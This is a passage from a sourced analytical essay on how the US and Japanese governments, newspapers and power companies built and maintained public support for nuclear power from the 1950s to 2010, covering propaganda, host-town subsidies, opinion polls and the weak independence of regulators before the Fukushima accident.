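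Only the last two rows in the table compare answers to the same question over time. If they are right, the share of Japanese who thought of the atom as harmful fell by 40 points in two years. Tanaka and Kuznick take the figures from a classified report on the American campaign and credit the change to more intense work by USIS. The report is weak evidence for this, because officials writing about their own propaganda had an interest in finding that it had worked. The direction of the change is more believable than its size. Low's *Visualizing Nuclear Power in Japan* (2020) also finds that polls showed growing support for peaceful uses by about 1958.

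Even if the 40-point fall was real, its cause would be unclear. The exhibitions ran until August 1957, but by the arithmetic above they could directly account for only about 3 points. Respondents may also have understood the word "atom" differently over time. In 1956, when the contaminated tuna was still a fresh memory, it could easily have meant bombs. In August 1957 Japan started its first reactor, imported from America, at a laboratory in Tokaimura, a village north-east of Tokyo. After that, "atom" could just as easily have suggested the laboratory. Tanaka and Kuznick add that the public wanted Japan to be a modern industrial power and knew that it was short of fuel, which people could have concluded without USIS.

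Better evidence may exist in the University of Tokyo's social science data archive (SSJDA), which holds the *Survey on the Use of Atomic Energy for Peaceful Purposes, 1956*. Approved researchers can download the dataset and could start there to find out how the public felt in the middle of the campaign.

By April 1956 the reactor budget, the Basic Law and Shoriki's commission were all in place, although on the Americans' own figures most Japanese still thought of atomic energy as a curse. This timing matters more to the history of oversight than the exact percentages, because it means the government was not responding to a popular demand for nuclear power that the campaign had created. At most, the campaign helped to prevent opposition to bombs from turning into opposition to reactors.

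### Godzilla, Astro Boy and Disney

Writers on Japan's nuclear history often cite popular entertainment when they discuss public opinion. Some of it reached far more people than any exhibition, but the most famous examples support opposite conclusions.

The film *Godzilla* opened in November 1954, eight months after the Bravo test. Hydrogen bomb tests disturb a prehistoric monster, which sinks ships and then burns Tokyo. The scientist who finds a way to kill it destroys his notes and dies with his invention because he fears that governments would turn it into another weapon. At the end, an older colleague warns that another Godzilla may appear if the tests continue. Low interprets the monster as a way for Japanese audiences to face the bomb's destructive force. The film does not deal with power stations, so a viewer could leave the cinema terrified of hydrogen bombs and still look forward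 to atomic electricity.

In Akira Kurosawa's 1955 film *I Live in Fear*, an elderly factory owner is so afraid of nuclear weapons that he tries to move his whole family to Brazil, and the fear destroys him. On 24 November 1955, while the exhibition was drawing crowds to Hibiya Park, the Yomiuri ran a column under the film's Japanese title, *Record of a Living Being*. The columnist complained that newspapers had hardly mentioned radioactive rain in Niigata, which would have made the front page a year earlier. He wrote that radioactive rain seemed to fall when leaders wanted to stress the horror of the bomb and to stop when they wanted to promote peaceful uses. He feared that peaceful atomic energy would turn out to be a passing fashion. One column can't show what the public thought, but its writer had noticed that the promotion was changing what editors thought worth reporting, which the polls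 missed.

Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, known in Japan as *Mighty Atom*, began in 1952. Its hero is a boy robot who runs on atomic energy and uses his strength to protect people. His robot sister is called Uran, after uranium. The stories showed children atomic power that was small, safe and used for good. Low argues that characters such as Astro Boy and Godzilla emotionally connected the Japanese public to the government's promotion of the peaceful atom.

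That is an interesting reading of the culture, but the dates don't fit it well as an explanation of opinion. Tezuka started the comic more than a year before Eisenhower's speech, so the American campaign did not inspire it. The television series that made the character a national favourite began only in 1963, well after the change that the polls of 1956 and 1958 seem to record. The comic's readers were also children, whom pollsters did not interview. Astro Boy is better evidence of the hopes that already existed in Japan in 1952 than of how anyone created them.

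Walt Disney's *Our Friend the Atom*, first shown on American television in January 1957, was openly promotional. The presenter, the German-born physicist Heinz Haber, retells the story of a fisherman who finds a sealed vessel and lets out a genie that threatens to kill him. The fisherman tricks the genie back inside and releases it again only when it promises to serve him. Haber compares the genie to the atom, which can now grant humanity three wishes: for energy, for food and health, and for peace. The atom is therefore dangerous in the first half of the story, but science has mastered the danger by the end, which is much the same idea that visitors had taken away from trying the magic hands.

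Shoriki's network, Nippon Television, showed the film in Japan around the New Year of 1958, between the two surveys in which the "harmful" figure dropped from 70 to 30 per cent. Few Japanese homes had a television yet, which is a reason to doubt that the broadcast caused much of the drop. There is also no survey of people who watched it, so its effect can't be separated from that of everything else that happened in those two years.

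The same gap affects research on less famous films. *PR映画が描いた「原子力平和利用」* (Seo, 2014), a study of Japanese public relations films from the 1950s and early 1960s, shows that the films presented atomic energy in the style of a science experiment. Seo concludes that they built up society's expectations of nuclear power. They may well have done so, but Seo studied the films' content and inferred their effect on audiences.

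### What the newspapers had been printing since 1945

Newspapers reached more people than the exhibitions did. In 1953 the Asahi sold 6.7 million copies a day, counting morning and evening editions together, the Mainichi 6.4 million and the Yomiuri 3.4 million. After the Fukushima accident, many Japanese authors attributed the change in public opinion in the 1950s to the Yomiuri and its owner, Shoriki. One of them, Junichiro Yamaoka, called Shoriki "a brilliant mind of mass manipulation". Takekawa thought it odd to explain a national change in opinion by the smallest of the three big newspapers, and read the editorials and articles on atomic energy in all three from 1945 to 1955.

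He found that newspapers were enthusiastic about atomic energy almost as soon as the war ended. On 16 August 1945, the day after the emperor announced the surrender, the Asahi reported that atomic energy would replace coal and oil in generating electricity. In 1946 a physicist told the Yomiuri's readers that it might be used to make rain and stop typhoons. The next year the Mainichi expressed hope that Japan would join a second industrial revolution driven by the atom. The enthusiasm continued after the first American hydrogen bomb test. On New Year's Day 1953, two months after the test, the Yomiuri gave two pages to a discussion among scientists under the headline "Hydrogen Bombs to Be Used for Peace". That September, an Asahi writer compared banning nuclear research to banning knives from the dinner table because somebody might commit murder with one.

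All of this came before Eisenhower spoke at the United Nations, but much of the material was American in origin: President Truman's announcements, an interview with the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and an essay by a chemist from the wartime bomb project. The occupation authorities also censored reporting on Hiroshima and Nagasaki until October 1949, and most Japanese did not see photographs of the destruction until the summer of 1952. For several years, then, newspaper readers learned about the promise of atomic energy while censors kept from them most of what it had done to people. Takekawa shows convincingly that Shoriki did not start the optimism, but not that it developed without American help.

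The newspapers disagreed about the first reactor budget, which the Diet voted for in March 1954. The Asahi called for its cancellation, arguing that politicians had ignored the scientists, while the Yomiuri thought it was time to build a reactor. The Yomiuri had finished a 31-article series, *Finally We Have Caught the Sun*, a few weeks earlier, and had given more space in it to weapons than to power stations. People who saw the Lucky Dragon's crew come ashore suspected radiation sickness because they had read about it in the series, and they tipped off the newspaper's reporters.

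Between March and September 1954 the Yomiuri also published ten editorials on the Lucky Dragon. Three strongly supported the anti-bomb movement that Shoriki and Shibata wanted to weaken. Takekawa infers that the two men could not, or did not, always control the editorial page. This inference is reasonable for 1954, but their press campaign only began in January 1955, so the editorials are poor evidence of how much control they had during the campaign. The column about radioactive rain is better evidence, because the Yomiuri printed it while its own exhibition was running.

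Shoriki's rivals did not simply follow his lead either. According to Bruno, the Asahi never mentioned the Tokyo exhibition, although it sponsored the same show in Kyoto and Osaka a few months later. The Mainichi favoured nuclear power, but it sponsored none of the exhibitions and attacked the American campaign as "a surge of shrewd commercialism" that had followed the radioactive rain.

Takekawa studied newspapers, and he says that how and when the wider public accepted nuclear power needs further research. If, as he finds, the three biggest newspapers had supported atomic energy steadily since 1945, their support cannot by itself explain why opinion was so gloomy in 1956 and so much brighter in 1958. Shoriki and USIS did, however, greatly increase the amount of coverage in 1955. The Tokyo papers alone printed more than 20,000 column inches about the exhibition in six weeks.

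For ten years every major newspaper told its readers that the bomb and the reactor were separate, and that Japan, as the bomb's first victim, had a special right to the reactor. This steady support probably also mattered because a reader who accepted the argument could join a mass movement against hydrogen bombs without asking how a power station might fail. No large newspaper gave opponents of nuclear power a regular platform, and neither Shoriki nor the CIA needed to arrange that.

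The newspapers did mention some of the risks. In July 1954 the Yomiuri warned in an editorial that peaceful reactors would also produce radioactive waste, and hoped that better technology would deal with it. In January 1955 the Mainichi ran a series of 15 articles on Japan's first steps in atomic energy. The eleventh said that an earthquake might cause an accident at a Japanese reactor and release deadly radioactive material, and that a small country might struggle to find anywhere to put the waste. The series as a whole still favoured going ahead with atomic energy.

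## How did government and utilities maintain support for nuclear power from 1958 to 2010?

After the American exhibitions ended, Japan's government and power companies took over promoting nuclear power. Their task was harder because USIS had wanted visitors to like the idea of nuclear power, while the power companies needed particular villages to sell them coastal land and then live beside a reactor for decades.

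Promotion of nuclear power gradually became permanent. Aldrich (2005), in *Japan's Nuclear Power Plant Siting*, traces the government's own publicity to 1964, when it declared 26 October Nuclear Power Day. In 1968 six people from the newspaper association and the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade body, spent more than 40 days studying nuclear programmes in the United States and Europe. According to Japan Press Weekly's *Media, the driving force of ‘safety myth’* (2011), a man from the broadcaster NHK led the delegation and came home convinced that the public had to understand that atomic energy was safe. The people who did this work later called it "public acceptance", or PA, and treated acceptance as something that good public relations could produce.

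### How Okuma and Futaba came to host a plant

TEPCO secured the site of Fukushima Daiichi before the government had any special funding to offer. *Hooked on Nuclear Power* (Onitsuka, 2012) describes how Governor Zenichiro Sato of Fukushima approached the company in 1958, hoping to bring industry to the prefecture. In 1961 prefectural officials and TEPCO proposed the plant to the leaders of Okuma and Futaba, two towns on a poor and thinly populated part of the coast. Both town assemblies voted that autumn to invite the plant.

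Okuma's assembly also set up a special committee to keep the negotiations confidential. When TEPCO's engineers inspected possible sites, young women from the company went with them so the group would look like hikers on holiday. Officials asked a local farmer, Tetsujiro Hashimoto, to lead a movement in favour of the plant and promised to secure his livelihood. He agreed, and TEPCO gave him a full-time job. Most residents heard about the project two years after the assemblies voted for it.

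By 1968 TEPCO had all the land for its Fukushima plant. Almost a third of it had belonged to the president of a property company, who wasn't using it, and Onitsuka thinks that few people yet knew what could go wrong at a reactor. Still, when the Atomic Industrial Forum asked residents of the two hamlets on the site whether they trusted the statement "Accidents will definitely not occur at a nuclear power plant", about 30 per cent said no. The American exhibitions had not mentioned accidents, but people in Fukushima were now being asked whether they believed an explicit promise that none would happen.

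The government also had reason to doubt that an accident was impossible. In 1959 the Science and Technology Agency estimated that an accident at Japan's first commercial nuclear plant, then being planned, would cost about twice the national budget. According to Onitsuka, the agency hid the report and denied for 40 years that it existed. The agency was estimating damage, not forecasting an accident, but the officials involved can hardly have thought one impossible.

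### The power-source laws of 1974

Secrecy worked only while residents knew little about reactors. An anti-nuclear movement grew in the 1970s, and in 1974 the Diet passed three laws that offered host towns money. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka and Yasuhiro Nakasone, who had led the campaign for the first reactor budget twenty years earlier, both worked hard for the laws.

The government raises the money through a levy on all electricity use, which Aldrich calls an "invisible" tax because few customers notice they are paying it. It then gives grants to towns that accept a power station, on terms designed mainly to promote nuclear plants. The grants are large for the first five years after construction starts, then fall to a quarter of that level once the plant is running. The town also collects property tax on the plant, but this income halves over the first five years, and the plant's taxable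 life is only 15 years.

Okuma shows how much a town could gain. In 1978 it collected 1.92 billion yen in taxes, of which 1.7 billion, or 88.5 per cent, came from the nuclear plant. It received the national grants as well. By 1979 the town's budget was 26.6 times its 1965 size, or roughly nine times after adjusting for a near tripling of Japanese prices. It built a sports centre with a swimming pool, a baseball field and a hall for Japanese archery. People in Futaba, which had fewer reactors and less money, wanted the same, and their town began an athletic park estimated to cost four or five billion yen.

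The grants shrank, but the towns still had to heat and staff the new buildings. Futaba's finances deteriorated in the 1990s, and in 1991 its assembly invited TEPCO to build two more reactors. In nearby Tomioka, which shared a second TEPCO plant with the town of Naraha, a health centre with a pool and hot spring cost 170 million yen a year to run. The mayor told the assembly in 2009 that the town had built too much and called the result "truly an administration-generated bubble". *New Challenges After Fukushima* argues that the government used power plants to redistribute money to poor regions but did not reduce the gap between regions as it had promised.

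Onitsuka blames this cycle of dependence for the concentration of Japan's reactors in a few places. The concentration mattered in 2011, because damage to several neighbouring reactors at once made each of them harder to bring under control. But the grants introduced by the 1974 laws cannot explain the reactors that melted down, because TEPCO had started building all six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi by the end of 1973. Property tax may have had some influence, since Futaba pressed TEPCO to hurry with its first reactor so that the revenue would start. The 1974 laws better explain why a town that already had two reactors asked for two more.

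The money also gave local officials a reason not to question safety. A host town's mayor and assembly had more reason than almost anyone outside the industry to ask whether the plant was safe, but they stood to lose most of the town's income if it closed. Futaba still withdrew its invitation for the two new reactors after it came out in 2002 that TEPCO had concealed problems at Fukushima Daiichi. By the time of the accident, however, the town and the company were planning the reactors again.

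### How the state chose and persuaded communities

Aldrich (2007), in *Site Fights*, compared close to 200 localities in Japan and concluded instead that the authorities chose, among technically suitable sites for reactors, those where they expected the least organised resistance. Fishing and farming cooperatives mattered most. Their members feared contamination and feared that customers would refuse to buy their produce. A locality where such groups had lost 80 per cent of their strength was almost 100 times as likely to be chosen as one where they had kept it.

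His clearest example is a pair of villages on the northern island of Hokkaido. In Tomari, which got three reactors, a third of the workers at first belonged to fishing cooperatives, but 15 years later, in 1995, less than 5 per cent still worked in fishing or farming. Nearby Taisei, where about a quarter of the workers kept fishing and farming, got no reactors.

The comparison has a timing problem. Tomari's first reactor began commercial operation in 1989, so at least some of the decline Aldrich measured came after the decision to build there. Power companies have to buy out fishing rights near a plant, and a plant offers other jobs, so the reactor may have caused part of the decline. The effect of weak cooperatives is also hard to separate from the effect of a weak economy. Aldrich says officials did not choose sites by economic conditions, but a village whose fishing is collapsing has fewer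 people to organise a protest and more reason to want the money.

The cooperatives had legal power as well as numbers. A company that wants to draw cooling water from the sea must buy the fishing rights, and two-thirds of the cooperative's members must approve the sale. Aldrich found that the industry ministry's energy agency therefore tried to win over fishermen, as it did women, young people and local politicians. It created jobs on fish farms and placed reassuring studies of reactor discharges in fishing magazines. From the early 1980s, it also held an annual ceremony to honour local officials who had helped site power plants. Mayors had worried that they would lose the next election if they supported a reactor, and the ceremony gave them favourable national coverage.

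Officials used most of these methods at Kaminoseki, a small town in Yamaguchi prefecture where the Chugoku Electric Power Company proposed a plant in 1981. They telephoned residents to find out how they felt. The company and the town used central government money to fly people to communities that hosted nuclear plants, and officials promised roads, clinics, homes for the elderly and loans for new businesses. Households received thousands of brochures about the safety of nuclear power, and middle-school pupils studied nuclear power in science lessons written by pro-nuclear government officials. Local officials flew to Tokyo to learn about the technology and how to present it to their neighbours.

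The people of Kaminoseki were targets of efforts to win support for nuclear power, but their town also volunteered for the plant. *Hatoko Comes Home* (Dusinberre and Aldrich, 2011) looks for the reasons in the town's own history. *The Kaminoseki Nuclear Power Plant* (Yamaguchi, 2011) presents supporters' own accounts of how hard it was to make a living there. But the town was deeply divided. On the island of Iwaishima, the fishing cooperative refused to give way and regularly blocked attempts to survey the site. In January 2011, three decades after the proposal, protesters were still fighting site preparation.

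The Japanese state often used police and compulsory purchase to build airports and dams, but Aldrich found that it did not do so for nuclear plants. He attributes this to opposition that was too strong and lasted too long. If he is right, the lavish spending on host towns shows how much resistance the government expected rather than how popular reactors were.

### The reactors that nobody built

Many communities turned the money down. Only 54 of about 95 attempts to site and build reactors since the war succeeded. Companies gave up on plants at Hohoku in 1994, Kushima in 1997, Ashihama in 2000, and Maki and Suzu in 2003. Projects were less likely to be completed where local civil society was stronger, according to an article by Aldrich summarised by the political science site Good Authority.

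The defeat at Maki, on the coast of the Sea of Japan, worried officials most. Many years after the siting process began, residents forced a referendum that stopped the town from selling land to the power company. Officials in the energy agency considered compulsory purchase of the land. Their internal memos, which Aldrich cites, show that they thought the plant would qualify as a public enterprise, but they feared the reaction and doubted they could prove that the plant had to be built on that spot. They also told Aldrich that compulsory purchase would have put off mayors elsewhere who might otherwise have wanted a reactor.

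By 2005, negotiating and building a plant took three times as long as it had three decades earlier, and the government could not spend all the money it raised from the electricity levy. Aldrich judged that reactors on new sites were "all but impossible". Existing host towns became more valuable to the industry because they were almost the only places left that might accept another reactor.

### The public-relations machinery

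The Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization, founded in 1969 to spread knowledge about the peaceful use of atomic energy, promoted nuclear power to the wider public. TEPCO's president sat on its board with representatives of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Japan Press Weekly's *Tax used to buy public approval for nuclear power generation* (2011) reports that the government funded 30 to 40 per cent of its work, including 322 million yen from two ministries in the 2009 financial year. That implies a total budget of around a billion yen, less than the town of Okuma alone had collected in taxes from its plant in 1978. The comparison suggests that winning a town's support cost much more than sending out lecturers, although the organisation was only one of several that promoted nuclear power and its budget did not include the power companies' own advertising.

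In 1991 the organisation gave the government and the power companies a report on how to win public acceptance. The report advised them to repeat their messages, because "Readers will forget newspaper articles after three days". It also advised them to recommend sympathetic commentators to the media, cultivate television directors and well-known news presenters, treat an accident as a "chance for promoting atomic energy", and make contact with anti-nuclear groups. It called the masses "selfish" for disliking nuclear power but not wanting blackouts either.

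Japan Press Weekly is hostile to nuclear power and presumably chose the most damaging lines. Some of the advice is ordinary public relations. People most want to know how a reactor works when there has been an accident, and explaining it then is not sinister in itself. But this was publicly funded advice to the government on how to manage people's reactions to accidents, and the organisation's board included the head of the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi.

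Kuroki, an official in the IAEA's public information division, describes the day-to-day work more fully and more favourably in *Outline of Public Acceptance Activities for Nuclear Energy in Japan*, written for a seminar in Cuba. The paper lists activities up to the 1993 financial year. Anyone could ring a free telephone line with questions. Touch-screen terminals in 60 public buildings let visitors explore a "Republic of Nuclear Energy". Promoters sponsored a special programme on Fuji Television and advertised on a radio sports show and in the Asahi and the Mainichi. They took "opinion leaders" on tours of power plants, and invited professors and other local intellectuals to small discussions, partly to find new lecturers. Local government staff could take courses in nuclear administration, including one on how to support their mayor on nuclear matters.

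Much of the promotional material was for children and women. Teachers attended 21 energy seminars in the 1993 financial year, up from 15 the year before. In one film for young schoolchildren, a strange animal called Motton eats the entire electricity output of a power station. In another, for older pupils, a girl travels from a desolate place to a utopia that relies on nuclear power, and the audience learns about earthquake tests along the way. The stated aim of one video was to teach children about energy "without forcing them but by letting them enjoy themselves". Women's magazines carried a monthly series of advertisements about household electricity use, and a women's club called the Ene-mates had a bulletin with a circulation of about 36,000.

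Kuroki repeatedly describes the purpose as "unbiased" understanding, but many of the entries also specify that people should conclude nuclear power is necessary and safe. The main explanatory book was meant to "remove their anxieties". The computer service Atomnet did carry information on "troubles" at plants. Most of the material was about energy supply, though, so a reader could learn a great deal about why Japan needed reactors without finding out how one might fail.

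Visitor centres at the plants reached even more people. The one at Shika used characters from *Alice in Wonderland*. The Genkai plant in Kyushu received 400,000 visitors in 2000 and 220,000 in 2007, according to *エネルギーに関する意識調査* (2008), the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's survey of attitudes to energy. In that survey, 17.7 per cent of respondents said they had visited a nuclear plant, more than six times the share of the public that the Atoms for Peace exhibitions had reached.

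It is hard to establish whether any of this changed opinion. The women's campaign had run since at least 1991, but in the 2008 survey only 22.9 per cent of women favoured nuclear power, compared with 47.4 per cent of men. Support among women might have been lower without the campaign, but these figures offer little evidence that it succeeded.

### What the polls recorded

The government polled the public about nuclear power every few years, usually in face-to-face interviews. The figures for 1990 come from ATOMICA (1998), an online nuclear encyclopaedia, and the later ones from Shizuoka Prefecture's *原子力発電に対する世論*, a summary of national polls.

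| Date | Question | Agreed | Anxious about nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Will nuclear power be the main source of electricity in future? | About 50% | 70% |
| August 1987 | Same question | About 60% | 86% |
| September 1990 | Is nuclear power necessary, since energy demand will grow and oil supplies may become unstable? | 64.5% | Not comparable |
| February 1999 | Should Japan promote nuclear power, actively or cautiously? | 42.7% | 68.3% |
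| December 2005 | Same question | 55.1% | 65.9% |
| 2009 | Same question | 59.5% | 53.9% |

The figures in the middle column do not form a single trend, because people can expect nuclear power to grow without wanting it to. The 1990 question also gave two reasons for answering yes, though 20.7 per cent still said no. Even in the last three polls, the wording of the answers differed slightly.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The second oil crisis struck the same year. In *National Opinions on Energy Issues*, Kato (2012) studied fifty years of polls by the Japanese media and found that the crisis made people aware for the first time of how important it was to secure energy supplies. The public therefore had new reasons both to fear reactors and to want them, and the two effects can't be measured separately. In a 1981 government survey, fewer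 than 60 per cent of respondents said they felt anxious about nuclear power.

Public anxiety about nuclear power was already rising before the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. It then rose another 16 points over three years, which the prime minister's office attributed to the accident. Over the same period, the share of people who expected nuclear power to become the main source of electricity also rose, by about 10 points. About half the public still wanted more reactors in 1990, though ATOMICA records that this share had fallen since 1987.

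Japan then had accidents of its own. In December 1995 liquid sodium, which burns on contact with air, leaked from the cooling system of Monju, a prototype reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used. The leak caused a fire but released no radioactivity. The operator then hid video footage of the damage, which harmed its reputation at least as much as the leak did. The government started a series of round-table discussions with the public in 1996. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (1997) conceded in *第30回原産年次大会 予稿集*, its programme for a conference in April 1997, that the public had not fully accepted the country's nuclear plans. By February 1999 only 42.7 per cent wanted to promote nuclear power. Half had wanted more reactors in 1990, but the survey question was different, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

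That September, workers at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction that lasted most of a day. Two of them died from radiation, and the authorities told people nearby to stay indoors. The Atomic Energy Commission's *第一分科会報告書（案） 国民・社会と原子力* (2000), a draft report on nuclear power and society, had separate chapters on the causes of public distrust and public anxiety. Yet by 2005 support for promoting nuclear power was 12 points higher than before the accident. Support may have dropped sharply and recovered between the two polls, which were almost seven years apart.

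Support kept rising until 2009, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *「原子力に関する特別世論調査」の結果のポイント*, a summary of that year's poll, suggests some reasons. Half the public knew that nuclear plants emit no carbon dioxide while generating electricity, up from 35.6 per cent in 2005. People who felt reassured mostly cited the plants' operating record. Another possible explanation is that people were paying less attention. Shimooka (2009) surveyed the public in October 2008 and found, in *意識調査にみる原子力発電に対する意識の変化*, that anxiety and distrust were falling, but so was interest in nuclear power, as people worried more about the economy.

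A year later, Shimooka (2010), in *原子力発電に関する公衆の意識の変化*, reported a change that the government's poll had missed. More people now wanted to abandon nuclear power, even though they felt less anxious about it, and they had become more hopeful about new sources of energy. Their earlier support had depended more on thinking there was no alternative than on trusting reactors.

Opposition nevertheless remained a minority view for decades. *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power Generation Measured in Continuous Polls* (Kitada, 2013) compared surveys by seven organisations and found that for 30 years only 20 to 30 per cent of people wanted to reduce or abolish nuclear power. This had risen to 70 per cent within six months of the Fukushima accident.

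### Approval and the plant next door

Junnosuke Kishida, an editorial writer at the Asahi, described his attitude to nuclear power as "yes, but", and the polls suggest that much of the country agreed with him. In 2009, 59.5 per cent of respondents wanted to promote nuclear power, but only 9.7 per cent of respondents wanted to do so actively. The rest of the supporters chose to promote it "cautiously".

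In the Atomic Industrial Forum's own survey of September 2008, approval shrank quickly as the question became more personal. The internet survey covered 2,235 people under 60, with an additional sample from towns that had nuclear plants.

| Opinion in September 2008 | Whole country | Host towns |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power will still be necessary | 52.6% | 62.1% |
| In favour of nuclear power | 35.0% | 44.9% |
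| Would support a plan to build a plant where they live | 13.9% | 37.1% |
| Would oppose such a plan | 56.4% | 34.5% |

People in the host towns were more willing than the rest of the country to have another plant, as one would expect after decades of grants, jobs and visits. But even in these towns, which had received the most money, respondents were about evenly split. The sample included only 243 people, so the gap between supporters and opponents is too small to show which group was larger.

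National support was broad but depended on the belief that Japan needed nuclear power. The government and the companies bought much of the local support, though some people, such as the fishermen of Iwaishima, refused the money. Officials kept working to maintain both national and local support because neither was secure.

The same survey shows that half a century of reassurance had left most people unconvinced, which complicates the usual account of the safety myth. About 65 per cent of the public worried that a major accident might happen. Only 24.8 per cent thought that Japan's nuclear plants operated safely, and 11.5 per cent thought the government monitored them well enough. People already feared an accident and put up with reactors because they seemed necessary, so officials had a strong motive to keep quiet about a plant's weaknesses rather than confirm those fears.

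## How independent was Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident?

Officials could play down a plant's weaknesses in public and still make the company fix them. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible for making companies fix such weaknesses, and the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) checked NISA's work. Both had considerable authority on paper.

### Legal powers

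NISA was part of METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the country's energy supply and promoted nuclear power. NISA reviewed applications, but the METI minister signed the licences and could suspend or revoke them. By law, the minister had to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion.

An IAEA team, mostly senior regulators from other countries, reviewed this arrangement during a six-day visit to Japan in June 2007. The team concluded in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly.

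The reviewers recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC, because the responsibilities of the various bodies seemed "intertwined". Later press reports made the review sound tougher. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the IAEA had advised Japan in 2007 to ensure its regulator's independence. Eco-Business' *Japan’s nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* cited the review as an example of doubts about NISA's independence, and added that Japan took no substantial action on the recommendation.

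The favourable verdict is still weak evidence that NISA was independent, because the reviewers relied heavily on NISA's self-assessment. They also compared NISA with the energy agency, although both answered to the same minister.

The prime minister appointed the NSC's five commissioners. The NSC could demand reports from NISA and had published about sixty safety guides, but the minister only had to consider its opinions. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) criticises the NSC for never making its safety requirements legally binding. (Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, chaired the parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC.) By 2007 the NSC and NISA had never come into conflict over a licence. The commissioners may have got their way in earlier discussions, but the absence of conflict may also mean that the NSC was a weak check on NISA.

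### Staff and expertise

NISA began with a staff of 260, about 90 of whom came from the Science and Technology Agency, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. After the fatal accident at Tokaimura in 1999, the government increased the NSC's staff from 20 to 92.

By 2007 about 350 people at NISA worked on nuclear safety. Another 460 worked at the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a support body that carried out inspections and analyses, and the NSC had about 110. Together the three bodies had roughly 17 people for each of Japan's 54 reactors. Another ministry had the final say on NISA's staff numbers, and the government was cutting administrative posts by 5 per cent over five years.

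NISA had two kinds of staff. Career officials joined METI after university and changed jobs every two or three years, often moving to other parts of the ministry. Specialists joined in mid-career, mainly from the private sector, including companies that built or ran reactors. So an official who had learned enough to challenge a power company might soon leave for a job in energy policy, while many of those who stayed had come from the industry. Hiring from the industry is hard to avoid when few other people understand reactors. Rotation was easier to change, and the IAEA's reviewers suggested that NISA reconsider it, particularly for senior managers.

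The industry also had information that NISA lacked. The power companies shared a database of faults and incidents, but NISA and JNES could not see its reports from international industry bodies. The reviewers noted that other countries had similar barriers. They also found that incidents at foreign plants had usually led to no action in Japan. In several cases the Japanese acted only after noticing the same danger at their own plants.

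Senior Japanese officials often retire to well-paid jobs in the industries they once supervised, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Kingston (2012) argues in *Japan's Nuclear Village* that the practice encouraged officials to enforce rules half-heartedly. Yukio Edano, METI's minister after the accident, acknowledged that one of TEPCO's vice-presidencies had long been reserved for a retiring METI official. Another former official, who had drafted the 2010 national energy plan calling for 14 new reactors, became a senior adviser at TEPCO in January 2011. He resigned after the appointment became public.

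These cases show close ties between METI and TEPCO, but not how many of NISA's own staff took such jobs or whether anyone relaxed a rule to get one. The concern still applies to NISA because its career officials belonged to METI and could expect to spend much of their working lives there.

The NSC's experts could also be close to the industry. Haruki Madarame testified for a power company in 2007, before becoming the NSC's chairman in 2010. When the plaintiffs argued that two backup generators might fail at once, he replied that worrying about such possibilities would "make it impossible to ever build anything". In February 2012 he told the Diet that regulators had wasted their time looking for excuses not to adopt stricter safety measures.

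### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 MITI received a letter from someone in the United States who claimed to have worked on General Electric's inspections at Fukushima Daiichi. The writer alleged that they had been made to sign a report on a 1989 inspection of Unit 1. The report did not mention that the steam dryer, a component inside the reactor, was cracked in six places, badly enough to need replacing.

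According to the Atomic Energy Commission's chronology of the case, MITI asked TEPCO to investigate the next day. The ministry and the company then exchanged letters, and officials visited the plant to check the records and equipment. A second letter arrived in November. NISA inherited the case when it opened in January 2001, and the scandal became public only in 2002.

Kingston gives a harsher account, writing that the ministry warned TEPCO's executives about the whistleblower and wanted to keep the story quiet. The chronology confirms that MITI went straight to the company, and that in August 2000 the informant still wanted to remain anonymous. Going to TEPCO might have been sensible for a technical fault, because the company had the records, but it was a poor way to find out whether TEPCO had falsified them.

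TEPCO eventually admitted to falsifying reports in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture*. After the story reached the press, the ministry shut down all the company's reactors for inspection. The Diet passed a law creating JNES, and companies had to include quality assurance in their safety programmes. In 2007 the government reported that seven of Japan's twelve power companies had admitted to falsifying safety records over thirty years.

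The IAEA's reviewers saw these disclosures as a success. After the Tokaimura accident, the government had set up a formal system for workers to report wrongdoing, and by 2007 NISA had received about 36 reports. The reviewers also praised METI for a wide-ranging investigation that uncovered many old incidents. The regulators acted firmly once the falsification became public, but for two years they had handled the most serious allegation mainly by corresponding with the accused company.

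### Upgrades that the companies did not want

In 2006 the NSC tightened its guide on earthquake safety, and NISA told power companies to check their existing plants against it. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes what happened at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO submitted an interim report on Unit 5 that covered the reactor building but only seven of the unit's many important pieces of safety equipment, and NISA accepted it. The final reports were due in June 2009, but TEPCO postponed them on its own until January 2016. It had learned that the plant needed many reinforcements, and NISA knew this too, but by March 2011 TEPCO had added none to the three reactors that later melted down.

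Part of the problem was that Japan, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out, had no legal system for backfits, which would have required owners of old plants to meet new standards. But NISA could still have objected to a delay of more than six years, and NAIIC found that the agency tacitly consented to it.

The rules on severe accidents were weaker still. In 1991 an NSC panel let the companies decide how to prepare for them. In 2007 the IAEA's reviewers wrote that Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than a plant was designed to withstand, "as Japanese plants are considered to be adequately safe". They suggested only that NISA continue to develop its approach to such accidents.

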